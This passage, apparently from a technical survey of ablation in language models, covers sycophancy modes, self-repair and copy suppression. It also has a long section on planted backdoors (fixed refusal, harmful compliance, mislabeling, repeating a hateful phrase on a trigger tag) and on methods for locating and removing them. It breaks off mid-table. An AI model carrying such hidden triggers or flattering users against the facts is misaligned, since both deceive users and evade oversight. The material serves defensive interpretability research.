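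To find out how compact each mode is, Jain and colleagues subtracted the neutral activation for the same situation from the mode's activation and found the main directions of the differences. They added the mode's average shift along eight of these directions to neutral runs at layer 18. They also projected 32 such directions out of the sycophantic runs at layer 22. The table's removal score is the resulting change in next-token probabilities as a share of the change from zeroing the whole layer, after correcting for random directions.

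| Mode | Shift recovered by adding 8 directions | Effect of removing 32 directions | Selective heads, out of 96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive affiliative | 86% | 6.3% | 26 |
| Strategic ingratiation | 98% | 0.8% | 0 |
| Defensive conflict-avoidant | 40% | 1.2% | 0 |

For the last column, the researchers zeroed each of the 16 heads in six layers. They counted a head as selective if zeroing it changed one mode's next-token probabilities more than 1.5 times as much as the average for the other two modes. One head in layer 22 scored 0.008 for the affiliative mode and 0.002 and 0.003 for the other two, a ratio of about 3.2.

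The main finding, in the middle row, is that eight directions are enough to produce almost all of the ingratiating shift, yet none of the 96 heads is dedicated to it. Both can be true because, as with refusal, many components can write along one direction. According to Jain and colleagues, ingratiation comes from general-purpose heads in earlier layers and from heads that all three modes share. A few directions could therefore be enough to detect or steer this mode, even though there is no small set of heads to delete. The low removal scores suggest that ingratiation doesn't have to pass through these directions either.

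The ranking of the modes by compactness is less certain. With 32 directions instead of eight, recovery is 77% for both the affiliative and ingratiating modes. At eight directions, the standard deviation of recovery across situations was also above 200 percentage points for the affiliative and conflict-avoidant modes, compared with 34 for the ingratiating mode.

The finding of "no dedicated head" also applies only to the 96 heads examined. Gemma 2 9B has 672, so the other 576 could include one for ingratiation. The affiliative heads are also poor targets for intervention. Zeroing the ten top-priority heads together had only 4.4% of the effect of zeroing a full layer. Zeroing a smaller group of six did about 18% as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that they substitute for one another.

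The experiments also suggest that attention patterns can be a poor guide to which heads contribute to sycophancy. The head whose attention shifted most under the sycophantic characters was in layer 26, and ablating it had almost no effect. Ablating a head in layer 30 had the most sycophancy-specific effect, but that head was unremarkable on all six attention measures.

### What the researchers checked afterwards

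| Study | Accuracy without pressure | Other forms of sycophancy | Length of dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen, Huang and colleagues | General benchmarks | Stated views | One challenge |
| Genadi and colleagues | First answers | None | One challenge |
| Li and colleagues | Only drift in next-token probabilities | Pushback and repeating a user's mistake | One challenge |
| Chen, Ying and colleagues | Same questions without the opinion | Pushback, by patching only | Two turns, by patching only |
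| O'Brien and colleagues | None | Several kinds of agreement | Single prompts |
| Jain and colleagues | None | None | Single prompts |

Jain and colleagues measured how ablation changed next-token probabilities, so it is unknown whether removing the 26 heads would make the model less agreeable. None of the six studies separately tested whether its intervention changed praise.

The largest gap in the evidence is longer conversations, where a user can keep pressing until the model gives in. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered Qwen3 30B toward false agreement in dialogues of up to five turns, which made it give in about a quarter of a turn earlier. This supports a causal role for the direction in longer dialogues, but it doesn't show that suppressing the direction, or ablating a few heads, would keep a model from giving in under repeated pressure.

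## How concentrated backdoors are, and when they can be cut out

A backdoor is a behavior, planted through the training data, that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a fixed phrase. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models and found that standard safety training didn't remove them. If developers can't train a backdoor away, they might still be able to find it and cut it out of the model.

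Backdoors are also the cleanest test of whether removing parts of a model can remove a behavior. Researchers plant them deliberately, so they know the trigger and can run the same prompt with and without it. The behavior is nearly all or nothing, so it is easy to measure by its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which it appears. Researchers can also train a clean twin, a model with the same training except for the backdoor examples, to see how the model would have behaved without the backdoor. That comparison is hard to make for refusal or sycophancy.

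The drawback is that a planted backdoor may be unusually simple. Researchers often add it in a short round of fine-tuning, which could leave it in fewer parts of the model than a behavior learned over the whole of training. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested this by pruning attention heads, MLP layers or individual weights from backdoored models. In some tests the backdoor failed before general ability did. But a backdoor that changes the sentiment of responses was at least as spread out as general ability, and it sometimes grew stronger as the model deteriorated.

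### Ablating the heads that respond to the trigger

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, studied three backdoors in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One made the model mislabel news stories, one made it answer every request with the same refusal, and one made it comply with harmful requests. To rank the attention heads, the researchers averaged each head's output over triggered prompts and pasted the average into runs without the trigger. A head ranked high if this raised the probability of the backdoor response. They then zeroed the top-ranked heads on triggered prompts. The table gives the attack success rate.

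| Model | Backdoor | Intact | 8 heads zeroed | 16 heads | 32 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | Wrong label | 100% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Harmful compliance | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong label | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
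| Qwen 2.5 7B | Harmful compliance | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

Thirty-two heads are about 3% of the heads in Llama and 4% in Qwen. The paper's headline claim, that ablating about 3% of heads cuts the success rate by over 90%, holds for two of the six cases. In Qwen, ablating 32 heads cut the refusal backdoor's success rate by only 9%, less than ablating 16 did.

The ranking method may explain part of this, because it finds heads that can help produce the behavior, whether or not the behavior depends on them. In Llama, pasting in a single head raised the per-token probability of the fixed refusal by about 20 percentage points, yet zeroing the top eight heads hardly affected that backdoor. Other heads probably carry the same signal, as in the OR gate described earlier.

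The kind of ablation may matter too. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single heads in certain critical layers lowered attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. The test disabled a head by making it attend equally to all the positions it can see, instead of zeroing its output. The backdoors also differed, so the two papers don't necessarily conflict.

As with refusal, a direction worked better than a set of heads. Yu and colleagues added up the average outputs of the top 32 heads and subtracted the resulting vector from the residual stream at one layer. At the best layer, this cut the success rates of all three backdoors in Llama to below 5%. In Qwen, the mislabeling backdoor's rate fell to zero, but the refusal backdoor still worked 25% of the time and the harmful one worked 56% of the time. Vectors built from random heads left every rate above 70%.

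### When the backdoor stops but the model doesn't recover

Yu and colleagues did not measure how their ablations affected the rest of the model, so general damage could explain some of the lower success rates. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, checked for such damage with the refusal backdoor. It reproduced the original numbers fairly closely, then used another language model to judge whether each response was a good answer, a flawed one or a refusal.

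With 32 heads ablated, Llama still refused about 99% of new triggered prompts when the judge counted refusals in any wording. The fixed refusal appeared on 65% of the prompts, and another 58 of the 256 responses were rewordings such as "We are sorry" in place of "I am sorry". In Qwen, ablation restored some good answers, but it began to harm responses to ordinary prompts at two heads, before it had weakened the backdoor, and the model started to refuse harmless requests that contained no trigger.

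Subtracting the vector also looked worse by this standard. In Llama, it had lowered the attack success rate by 95%, but it recovered only 46% of the good answers lost to the trigger. In Qwen, the figures were 75% and 28%. Intervening at the layer with the lowest attack success rate in Llama also worked poorly, because nearly 70% of the resulting responses were a slightly different refusal.

These results apply to one of the three backdoors. An exact-match test is especially misleading for a fixed refusal, because a refusal is easy to reword. The result for mislabeled news may be more reliable. Still, a low attack success rate is convincing only if the model also responds normally to triggered prompts and keeps its abilities on ordinary ones.

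### Searching for the parts to cut

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with the one behind *Backdoor Attribution*, ran those checks in *SafeSeek*. They gave every neuron an on/off switch and trained the switches on 100 examples, rewarding normal responses with and without the trigger and penalizing the number of neurons turned off. They counted single output units of the attention matrices as neurons, so the shares below aren't comparable with shares of MLP neurons alone. The table shows attack success on a different dataset from the one used to plant the backdoor and find the neurons.

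| Backdoor | Llama 3.1 8B: neurons removed | Attack success | Qwen3 8B: neurons removed | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed refusal | 0.42% | 100% → 0.4% | 0.18% | 99.6% → 5.5% |
| Harmful compliance | 0.13% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 0.13% | 89.5% → 6.3% |
| Wrong label | 0.14% | 100% → 30.1% | 0.08% | 100% → 6.6% |

No score on school math, MMLU or a test of everyday situations fell by more than 3.3 points. Responses to triggered prompts also became about as similar to the reference answers as the model's responses were before the backdoor was planted. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, this is much better evidence than the earlier head ablations that removing it restores normal behavior. When the search could remove only whole heads, it removed 3.6% of them and left attack success at 14.4% on the new dataset, so here too the count depends on the unit being removed.

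One failed variant shows why these checks are needed. Without a technique that keeps the switches strictly on or off during training, the search removed only 0.1% of neurons and cut attack success to zero, but the school-math score also fell from 72.5% to zero and MMLU fell to the level of guessing.

The claim that the backdoor is separate from the model's normal abilities is less secure. *SafeSeek* also searched for a small set of neurons that could produce the backdoor with all others switched off. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, this set made up about 1.7% of neurons, and its overlap with the cleaned model was also about 1.7%. These figures imply that nearly all of the set is still in the cleaned model, although *SafeSeek* presents the small overlap as a sign of separation. Cutting 0.42% of neurons may therefore have disabled the backdoor while leaving most of the parts that can produce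 it. Alternatively, training the switches may have created a way of producing the fixed refusal that the intact model never used.

### Backdoors that use ordinary machinery

A trigger can also activate parts that the model already uses for something else. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses general text. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

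The researchers found the ten heads that mattered most for each trigger by patching between runs with the real trigger phrase and runs with a fake Latin one. They found the top ten heads for ordinary French or German the same way, by patching between texts in that language and English texts. The two sets shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language, when chance would give almost none. Many of the same heads also represented Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in these models, so the backdoor did not create these heads.

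Deleting the shared heads should therefore harm the ordinary behavior as well. For German, deleting them made German text harder for the model to predict, both after the trigger and after a German passage. For French, it had almost no effect in the two larger models, perhaps because they saw so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it. So removing the backdoor's heads damages the ordinary ability unless the model has another way to produce the same behavior, in which case the backdoor may be able to use that too.

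It may be possible to cut the link between the trigger and the shared heads instead. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) looks for that link with SAEs trained on the 1B and 8B Gaperon models. Earlier work on the French trigger had shown that the signal passes through the residual stream at the trigger's last token. Disrupting the whole stream there can stop the language switch but can also damage normal abilities, so the researchers looked for a few features to remove at that token.

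Features from attention, MLPs and the residual stream all distinguished triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text almost perfectly. At layer 15 of the 8B model, however, only the residual-stream features gave much control over the behavior. Ablating a selected set of them lowered the rate of French responses from 82% to 3%, and ablating another set lowered the rate of German responses from 92% to zero. Removing the attention or MLP features had little effect, even though some of them detected the trigger without error. As with the sycophancy probes, a part of the model can detect a behavior accurately without causing it. The main experiments measured only the language switch, so the side effects of ablating these features are unknown.

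A backdoor can also share its direction with other behavior. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes edits to a model's weights that remove a backdoor's direction. For a backdoor that steers sentiment, removing the direction alone was effective but raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 points, apparently because the edit also weakened refusal. Protecting several refusal directions and making the edits one after another reduced this increase to 5.8 points. Editing the early layers too removed the backdoor completely and reduced the increase to about 2 points, but the loss of general ability rose from 0.2% to around 4%.

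### LoRA and the top-k rule

The studies described so far searched for backdoors after ordinary training, which did not control where in the model they formed. Another approach is to change the fine-tuning method so that what it adds is easier to take apart. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) start from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used way to fine-tune large models that takes relatively little compute.

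LoRA leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here A reduces the input to r numbers (the latents), B turns them back into a full-size output, and α sets the strength of the update. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The trained pair A and B is called an adapter. Because W never changes, deleting all the adapters removes everything the model learned in fine-tuning, including any backdoor and any useful skills. The aim is therefore to delete only part of the adapters.

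Ordinary LoRA latents are poor units for locating a backdoor because they depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Suppose an adapter has two latents, z₁ and z₂, and adds z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ to the output, where b₁ and b₂ are the columns of B. Another adapter could use the latents z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, with the columns (b₁ + b₂)/2 and (b₁ − b₂)/2. The two adapters always produce the same output, but zeroing the first latent has a different effect in each.

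TopKLoRA also sets negative latents to zero and then keeps only the k largest at each token. If the latents are (3, −2, 5, 1) and k is 2, the adapter uses (3, 0, 5, 0) and adds 3b₁ + 5b₃, scaled by α/r. These steps rule out mixtures like the one above, so each latent's row of A determines when it is active, and its column of B determines what it adds. The latents resemble SAE features, but training optimizes them for the fine-tuning task and not for reconstructing activations, so there is no reconstruction error that could hide part of the backdoor.

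### Testing whether a circuit is complete

Masiak and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 7B to follow instructions, and to repeat a hateful phrase when a prompt started with a trigger tag. They put adapters on one layer, nine layers or all layers, and trained five models for each setup. They ranked the latents by how much each contributed to the difference between a prompt with the trigger tag and the same prompt with a harmless tag.

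Starting from the top of the ranking, they tested larger and larger sets of latents until one passed two tests:

- **Necessity:** with the set zeroed, the backdoor appears on none of 1,000 triggered prompts.
- **Sufficiency:** with every other latent zeroed, the backdoor appears about as often as in the intact model, within two standard errors.

The first set to pass both tests is called the "verified circuit". The tests are strict, but they apply only to the adapters. The original model keeps running throughout, so a circuit is sufficient only in combination with that model's billions of untouched weights. The percentages below are shares of the adapters' latents and can't be compared with shares of a whole model.

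To measure damage, a language model scored responses to ordinary instructions from 1 to 5. Retention is the share of the fine-tuning benefit that survives:

retention = (ablated score − original model's score) / (intact score − original model's score)

The table gives medians over five models for ordinary ("dense") LoRA and TopKLoRA with the same number of latents. The random-set columns show how often the backdoor still worked after the researchers zeroed a random set as large as the circuit.

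| Model, adapter placement | Circuit size: dense | Circuit size: TopK | Random set: dense | Random set: TopK | Retention: dense | Retention: TopK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B, one layer | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 97% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2B, nine layers | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0% | 100% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2B, all layers | 41.2% | 3.4% | 80% | 100% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 1.5B, one layer | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
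| Qwen 1.5B, nine layers | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0% | 92% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 1.5B, all layers | 58.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 100% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

In the nine-layer Gemma models, the median circuit has about 300 of 4,032 latents with TopKLoRA and 2,800 with dense LoRA. The TopKLoRA circuit is smaller in all 30 matched pairs of models. The training method therefore strongly affects how concentrated the same backdoor is.

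The random sets are weaker evidence than they look because each is as large as the circuit it is compared with, so a small circuit passes this control more easily. Removing a random 7% of a dense adapter might also leave the backdoor intact. The control does show that dense circuits covering most of an adapter do little to locate the backdoor.

How well a model follows instructions after the circuit is removed depends on both sparsity and the number of layers with adapters. With adapters in one layer, the two smaller models lost most of their instruction-following under both TopKLoRA and dense LoRA. With adapters in all layers, the models usually kept it under both methods. The practical advantage of TopKLoRA is therefore clearest with nine layers. Qwen 7B kept its instruction-following with TopKLoRA in all three placements, but there was no dense LoRA model of that size for comparison.

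Stopping the backdoor takes fewer latents than reproducing it, as with the IOI circuit. Zeroing the top 1.2% to 6.8% of TopKLoRA latents was enough to stop the backdoor on every test prompt, compared with 20.6% to 38.9% for dense LoRA. Zeroing the full circuits also nearly eliminated the hateful phrase on 4,000 new triggered prompts per model, where it appeared at most three times in any model. The backdoor may not have caused all of those responses, since one of the prompts contained "I hate doing chores".

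### Comparison with a clean twin

Masiak and colleagues also trained clean Gemma models with the same settings and random seeds as the backdoored ones, but without the backdoor examples. The table gives average scores on ordinary instructions. The original model scored 1.02 before fine-tuning.

| TopKLoRA placement | Clean twin | Backdoored, intact | Backdoored, circuit removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
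| One layer | 2.76 | 2.78 | 1.66 |
| Nine layers | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.06 |
| All layers | 3.47 | 3.44 | 3.50 |

Before ablation, the backdoored models did as well as their twins without the backdoor, so any drop afterward comes from the ablation rather than the backdoor training. When the adapters were on several layers, removing the circuit left a model about as good as one that never had the backdoor. The nine-layer models lost slightly under 0.1 points, which is small but more than chance would explain.

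A strict definition of unlearning requires this kind of comparison, but this one measures only response quality. Two models can score the same while one still contains most of a backdoor. The researchers didn't retrain the ablated models and their twins to see whether the ablated ones would learn the backdoor faster.

### Several sufficient circuits in one model

Something may stay behind because the search can find different circuits that pass the same tests. Masiak and colleagues saw this when they repeated part of the search on the one-layer Gemma models, considering latents for removal in random order instead of from least to most important. The median circuit grew from 22% to 61% of the adapter. The sets of latents identified as essential in different searches overlapped by only 7% to 23%, with a shared core of three to nine latents.

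Two different circuits can each be necessary and sufficient for the same backdoor. Suppose a backdoor needs latent P together with either Q or R. Keeping only P and Q preserves the backdoor, and zeroing both stops it, because R can't work without P. The same is true of P and R, with Q and R swapped. Deleting P and Q disables the backdoor but leaves R in the adapter, so training might need to rebuild only P to restore it.

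A verified circuit is therefore one complete way to produce the behavior, and its size depends on the search. The tests seem sound. A further experiment restricted the backdoor to known latents using gradient routing, a training method that confines what a model learns from chosen examples to chosen parts. In the widest version, where the backdoor could use one-eighth of the latents, a median of 98% of the circuit that the search found was within those latents.

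The same experiment showed that adding latents to a sufficient circuit can make it fail. The full set of designated latents, with nothing else kept, passed the sufficiency test in only two of eleven models, but a smaller selection of them passed in all eleven. Some of the designated latents evidently suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is off.

### When nobody knows the trigger

All of the TopKLoRA results depend on knowing the trigger. The method ranks latents for removal by comparing triggered prompts with otherwise identical harmless ones, and the necessity test counts responses to triggered prompts. Masiak and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a known trigger is often unrealistic, since a real attacker would keep it secret. They also tested only one simple kind of trigger, a fixed tag, and no model larger than 7 billion parameters. The defender must also have fine-tuned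 the model with TopKLoRA, so the method doesn't help with a model that someone else has already trained in the ordinary way.

Antoun and colleagues came closer to the realistic case by training SAEs on text with the triggers removed. At layer 26 of the 8B model, ablating features from these SAEs lowered triggered French from 75% to 39% and triggered German from 92% to 39%. But the researchers still chose the features using triggered prompts, and they conclude that tracing the path from trigger to behavior requires such prompts.

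Some defenses don't need to know the trigger in advance. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, found that a trigger makes the attention patterns of some heads unusually similar. Their method detects this similarity, trains the suspicious heads to behave more like the safe ones, and then fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples. It can act only once an input activates the backdoor. They retrain the heads instead of deleting them, and note that an earlier defense based on deleting heads works mainly when the trigger is a single word. When the trigger is a whole sentence, the model's attention is spread over many tokens, so no head stands out as clearly.

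Lin, Yu and colleagues, in *Backdoor Collapse*, describe another defense that doesn't require knowing the trigger. They report that when defenders add their own backdoors to a compromised model, the hidden backdoor's internal representations cluster with those of the added ones. The defenders can then use the added backdoors to act on the hidden one without first finding the specific parts of the model that carry it.

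## How other components offset an ablation

Several of the ablations described so far changed the output less than expected. The clearest case was the IOI task, where ablating GPT-2 small's three name movers had little effect because other heads compensated. Researchers disagree about whether such compensation is a response to damage or a side effect of how the intact model works.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

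Suppose an ablation changes a component's output from its normal value z to a replacement z′, and Y is the logit of the answer. McGrath and colleagues distinguish two effects:

total effect = Y(z′, with all later components responding) − Y(z)

direct effect = Y(z′, with all other components held at their normal values) − Y(z)

An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect. Researchers can usually calculate its direct effect without running the model again, because the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, each of which contributes separately to each logit. An early head that only passes information to later heads may have a large total effect but no direct effect.

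For a component that adds to the answer's logit itself, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. Ablation removes the component's own contribution, and it may also deprive later components of information they use. When the total effect turns out smaller, something has compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this for an attention head as

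self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution to it. In their example, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token, and ablation reduces that contribution to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

If the logit had fallen by 0.8 instead, the result would be −0.3. For a head that supports the right answer, Rushing and Nanda interpret a negative value as breakage, meaning later components did worse without the head. A value above 0.5 would mean the ablation raised the correct logit.

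### The hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues measured both effects in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts like the ones about athletes and their sports. They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time at the last token, using activations from 15 other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. The late MLP layers also compensated. In the intact model they lower the logit of the model's top answer, which the paper calls erasure, and they lowered it less once the ablation had weakened that answer. After ablations at middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention contributed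 more of the compensation after ablations in earlier layers. By the time the ablated layer was layer 23, nearly all of the compensation came from reduced erasure, and the ablated layer's direct effect predicted 92% of the variation in the response.

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads in GPT-2 small came from dropout, which favors redundancy. But Chinchilla 7B also compensates for ablations and was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training sometimes accidentally disables components and so favors redundancy in the same way, but they didn't test this.

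Their toy model separates erasure from repair. A component outputs x, which normally equals the input u, and a later component adds f:

y = x + f

In the erasure version, f = −x. In the repair version, f is zero while x equals u, and u otherwise. With u = 5, ablating the first component by setting x to zero gives:

| | f, intact | Output, intact | f, ablated | Output, ablated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
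| Erasure | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The ablation changes neither output, so the total effect is zero in both versions. The self-repair formula also gives 5 for both, because f rises by 5 each time. Only the intact model's values distinguish erasure, where the first component never influenced the output, from repair, where it supplied the whole answer until something replaced it.

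### Copy suppression

Erasure also occurs in single attention heads. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain what L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

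The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. For 95.7%, the head attends most strongly to a token when the stream is predicting that token. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except these two operations, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

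Copy suppression produces self-repair automatically. In the IOI task, the name mover heads copy "Mary", and L10H7 responds by suppressing "Mary". When the name movers are ablated, the residual stream predicts "Mary" less strongly, so L10H7 suppresses it less. The two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair after this ablation.

Backup name movers contribute to the rest by raising the logits of the names they attend to. They attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying, so ablating the name movers makes the backup heads copy "Mary" more. The ablation also makes the negative heads suppress "Mary" less, and both changes raise its logit.

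The suppressors also compensate for each other. If researchers ablate L10H7, the second negative head, L11H10, suppresses a token more, because L10H7 has not already weakened the stream's prediction of it. McDougall and colleagues suggest that such heads form because they correct overconfident predictions or naive copying, but leave the question open.

### Single heads on ordinary text

The hydra study ablated whole layers, and the copy-suppression study measured self-repair on one narrow task. Rushing and Nanda tested whether ablating a single head on general text also triggers self-repair. They resample-ablated individual heads in models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, mostly on a million tokens of The Pile, a large collection of text. Because a typical head matters for few tokens, they focused on the 2% where each head had its largest direct effect.

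Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the head had contributed on the next. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relationship between the direct effect and the loss from ablation. An average such as "70% restored" can therefore combine many prompts where compensation is negligible with others where it is complete.

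Even heads in the last layer of Pythia 1B showed self-repair. Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so no later component could respond to the ablation of those heads.

### Normalization as a source of repair

The explanation is a rescaling step that most accounts of transformers treat as a technicality. Just before the model computes its logits, LayerNorm (or a close variant) divides the stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head changes S to S′. For a last-layer head, Rushing and Nanda derive

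Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Self-repair is 0.19, although no component has changed its output. The 2% rescaling has this much effect because it applies to the whole logit, not just the head's share.

This kind of repair requires S to be larger than S′, which means the ablation must shorten the stream. That is likely when the head was writing in the same direction as the rest of the stream, which often happens when several components support the same token. For one head in Pythia 160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, resample ablation shortened the stream 91% of the time, mean ablation 99% and zero ablation 100%. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head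 had been supporting it. Zero ablation can make a useful head look useless, or even harmful, just by shortening the stream.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They describe the figure as indicative rather than precise. The share offset on single tokens was often extreme, so they capped it between 0% and 100%. An average of 30% could partly mean that normalization offset the whole effect in about 30% of cases.

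Some of this "repair" also depends on how the direct effect is defined. The usual calculation keeps S fixed, so any change in S counts as a response to the ablation. If the direct effect included the rescaling, this part of self-repair would disappear. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that, for heads in GPT-2 small, the fixed-scale calculation was off by about half the size of the true direct effect on average. In versions retrained to work without LayerNorm, the calculation was exact.

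### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the MLP response to individual neurons, through an effect they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron reacts by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and self-repair is 0.7.

A few neurons often do a large share of the compensating after an ablation. When one head just before the last MLP layer of Llama 7B was ablated, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect by itself in over 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. Which neuron compensates most depends on the prompt. In a similar test on Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed by small amounts that largely canceled out, so the full response is less sparse than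 it appears from the top neurons alone.

One possible reason for this redundancy is what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the stream holds a working estimate of the answer, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. If a head fails at its task, the error remains, and a later head with the same ability can correct it. In support, they note that backup name movers move names on some ordinary text. These heads also start doing so in the IOI task when they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. However, other components don't seem to compensate when previous-token and induction heads are ablated, which is evidence against the hypothesis, though that observation is anecdotal.

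They also warn that ablation puts the model in states that no real input would produce, so some apparent repair may be just a side effect of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) finds that compensation in one vision model depends on what the ablated block had computed, not on the size of the change, so the disturbance can't be the whole explanation there.

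### Accounting for all of the repair

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, put these sources into one equation for the IOI task:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that the ablation removes, and H is the harm that reaches the output. R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalization. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the name led to 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced copy suppression accounted for 0.32 and other components for 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalization.

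They then removed a similar contribution from six Pythia models and measured the harm under three conditions. In the first, every component could respond. In the second, they held the main backup heads at their normal outputs, and in the third they also held the copy-suppression heads at theirs.

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Harm, all responding | Harm, backups held | Harm, backups and suppressors held |
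| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, the ablation did no harm when the other components could respond, so anyone looking only at the output would have concluded that these heads were irrelevant to the task. In the three larger models, more than half of the loss reached the output. Preventing the other components from responding increased the harm in every model, which is direct evidence that their responses reduce it.

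Part of the difference comes from copy suppression. In the intact 410M model, the suppressing heads subtract about 1.1 logits, or 25% of the final score, so an ablation that reduces this suppression can offset much of its own effect. In the 12B model, they subtract only 0.2 logits, or 5%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot the answer in their middle layers and then correct it, while larger models need less correction.

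Holding the backup heads fixed in the 12B model increased the harm by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the attention heads offset only 0.07. Some heads' responses may hurt the answer and cancel the helpful ones, but the researchers didn't test this.

Size alone doesn't determine how much a model compensates for an ablation, so this result doesn't show that large models in general repair themselves less. It comes from IOI prompts built from templates. On factual prompts, Chinchilla 7B, which is about as large as Pythia 6.9B, recovered about 70% of the loss at middle layers. The two studies don't conflict, because they removed different units with different kinds of ablation.

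### Treating an ablation as a dose

Most of these studies compare an intact model with an ablated one. Comparing only these two states can't show whether a backup component switches on when a signal disappears or always responds in proportion to the signal. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to settle this by varying the signal in steps.

In one experiment, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed attribute. In each model, much of the verdict depended on one or two MLP neurons (the "core"). Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer.

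The researchers then set the core to values between and beyond those two activations. If a neuron's activation is a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, a dose λ sets it to

(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's activation. Other kinds of ablation also correspond to doses. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false partner:

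| Intervention | New activation | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 or 1 | +1 | +1 |
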